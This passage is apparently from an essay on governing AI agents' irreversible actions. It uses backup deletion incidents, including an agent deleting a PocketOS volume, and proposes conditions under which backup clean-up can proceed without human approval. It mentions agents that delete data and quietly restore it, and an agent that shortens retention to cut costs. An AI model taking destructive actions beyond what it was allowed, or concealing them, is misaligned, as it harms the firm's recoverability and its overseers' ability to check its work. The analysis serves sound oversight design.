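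Some recovery routes have never worked, and classifying the agent's actions won't reveal this. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a Railway customer, mycal2, repeatedly tried to restore a database from a backup. Each attempt created a volume that never connected to the database, and the system later deleted it. Staff eventually recovered the data another way and explained that the normal restore "was never going to work" because the backups themselves were faulty. The television backup may also never have worked, or it may have worked until shortly before the deletion. A firm can find out whether its backup works only by doing a trial restore.

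Like other incident reports, these cases don't show how often such deletions happen, and they leave out any agent that deleted something and quietly restored it. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, while the other customer's deletion, through the same Railway command, was reported only on a support forum. Press reports can also include incidents that never happened, and the television season story is probably an example. No one has rerun the PocketOS task with a stricter gate to see whether the agent would have stopped, asked or found another way to delete the volume.

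### Routine clean-up

Treating every backup expiry as an irreversible action that needs approval seems unworkable, because backup systems delete old copies all the time. Railway's *Backups* describes schedules that keep daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. With daily copies, someone would have to approve a deletion every day, and would soon stop reading the requests.

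Every expiry does destroy something, namely the chance to go back to that particular day. The difference is that a person accepted this loss when choosing the schedule. An agent's deletion of old backups can run as routine clean-up if software confirms all of the following:

- A person set the retention period in advance, and the call neither shortens it nor deletes a copy early.
- A minimum number of newer copies will remain, and someone has successfully restored from one of them recently.
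- At least one of those copies is beyond the reach of the agent's credential.
- The live data is intact, nobody is investigating an error in it, and no legal duty requires the firm to keep the old copy.

The minimum number matters because an agent can delete backups one at a time, and each deletion looks harmless while others remain. The last condition matters because the oldest copy is sometimes the only one without errors. If the firm discovers on Monday that its client balances have been wrong for three weeks, that night's clean-up could delete the last correct figures.

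If any condition fails, the rule applies and a person decides. That person may still approve the action, since a firm can have good reason to destroy every copy, for example when a former client has a legal right to have their data erased.

Changing the schedule always fails the first condition, even when it looks like routine maintenance. Suppose the firm keeps daily and weekly copies on Railway's terms, and an agent told to cut storage costs drops the weekly ones. This saves a few dollars, and every file still opens normally the next morning, but the firm has less time to recover from an error. The last weekly copy made before an error may be up to seven days old when the error occurs, so it would have remained available for at least 20 more days. The last clean daily copy remains available for at least five. If errors take ten days on average to be discovered, with the same exponential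 distribution as before, dropping the weekly copies raises the chance of finding one too late from at most 14% to as much as 61%.
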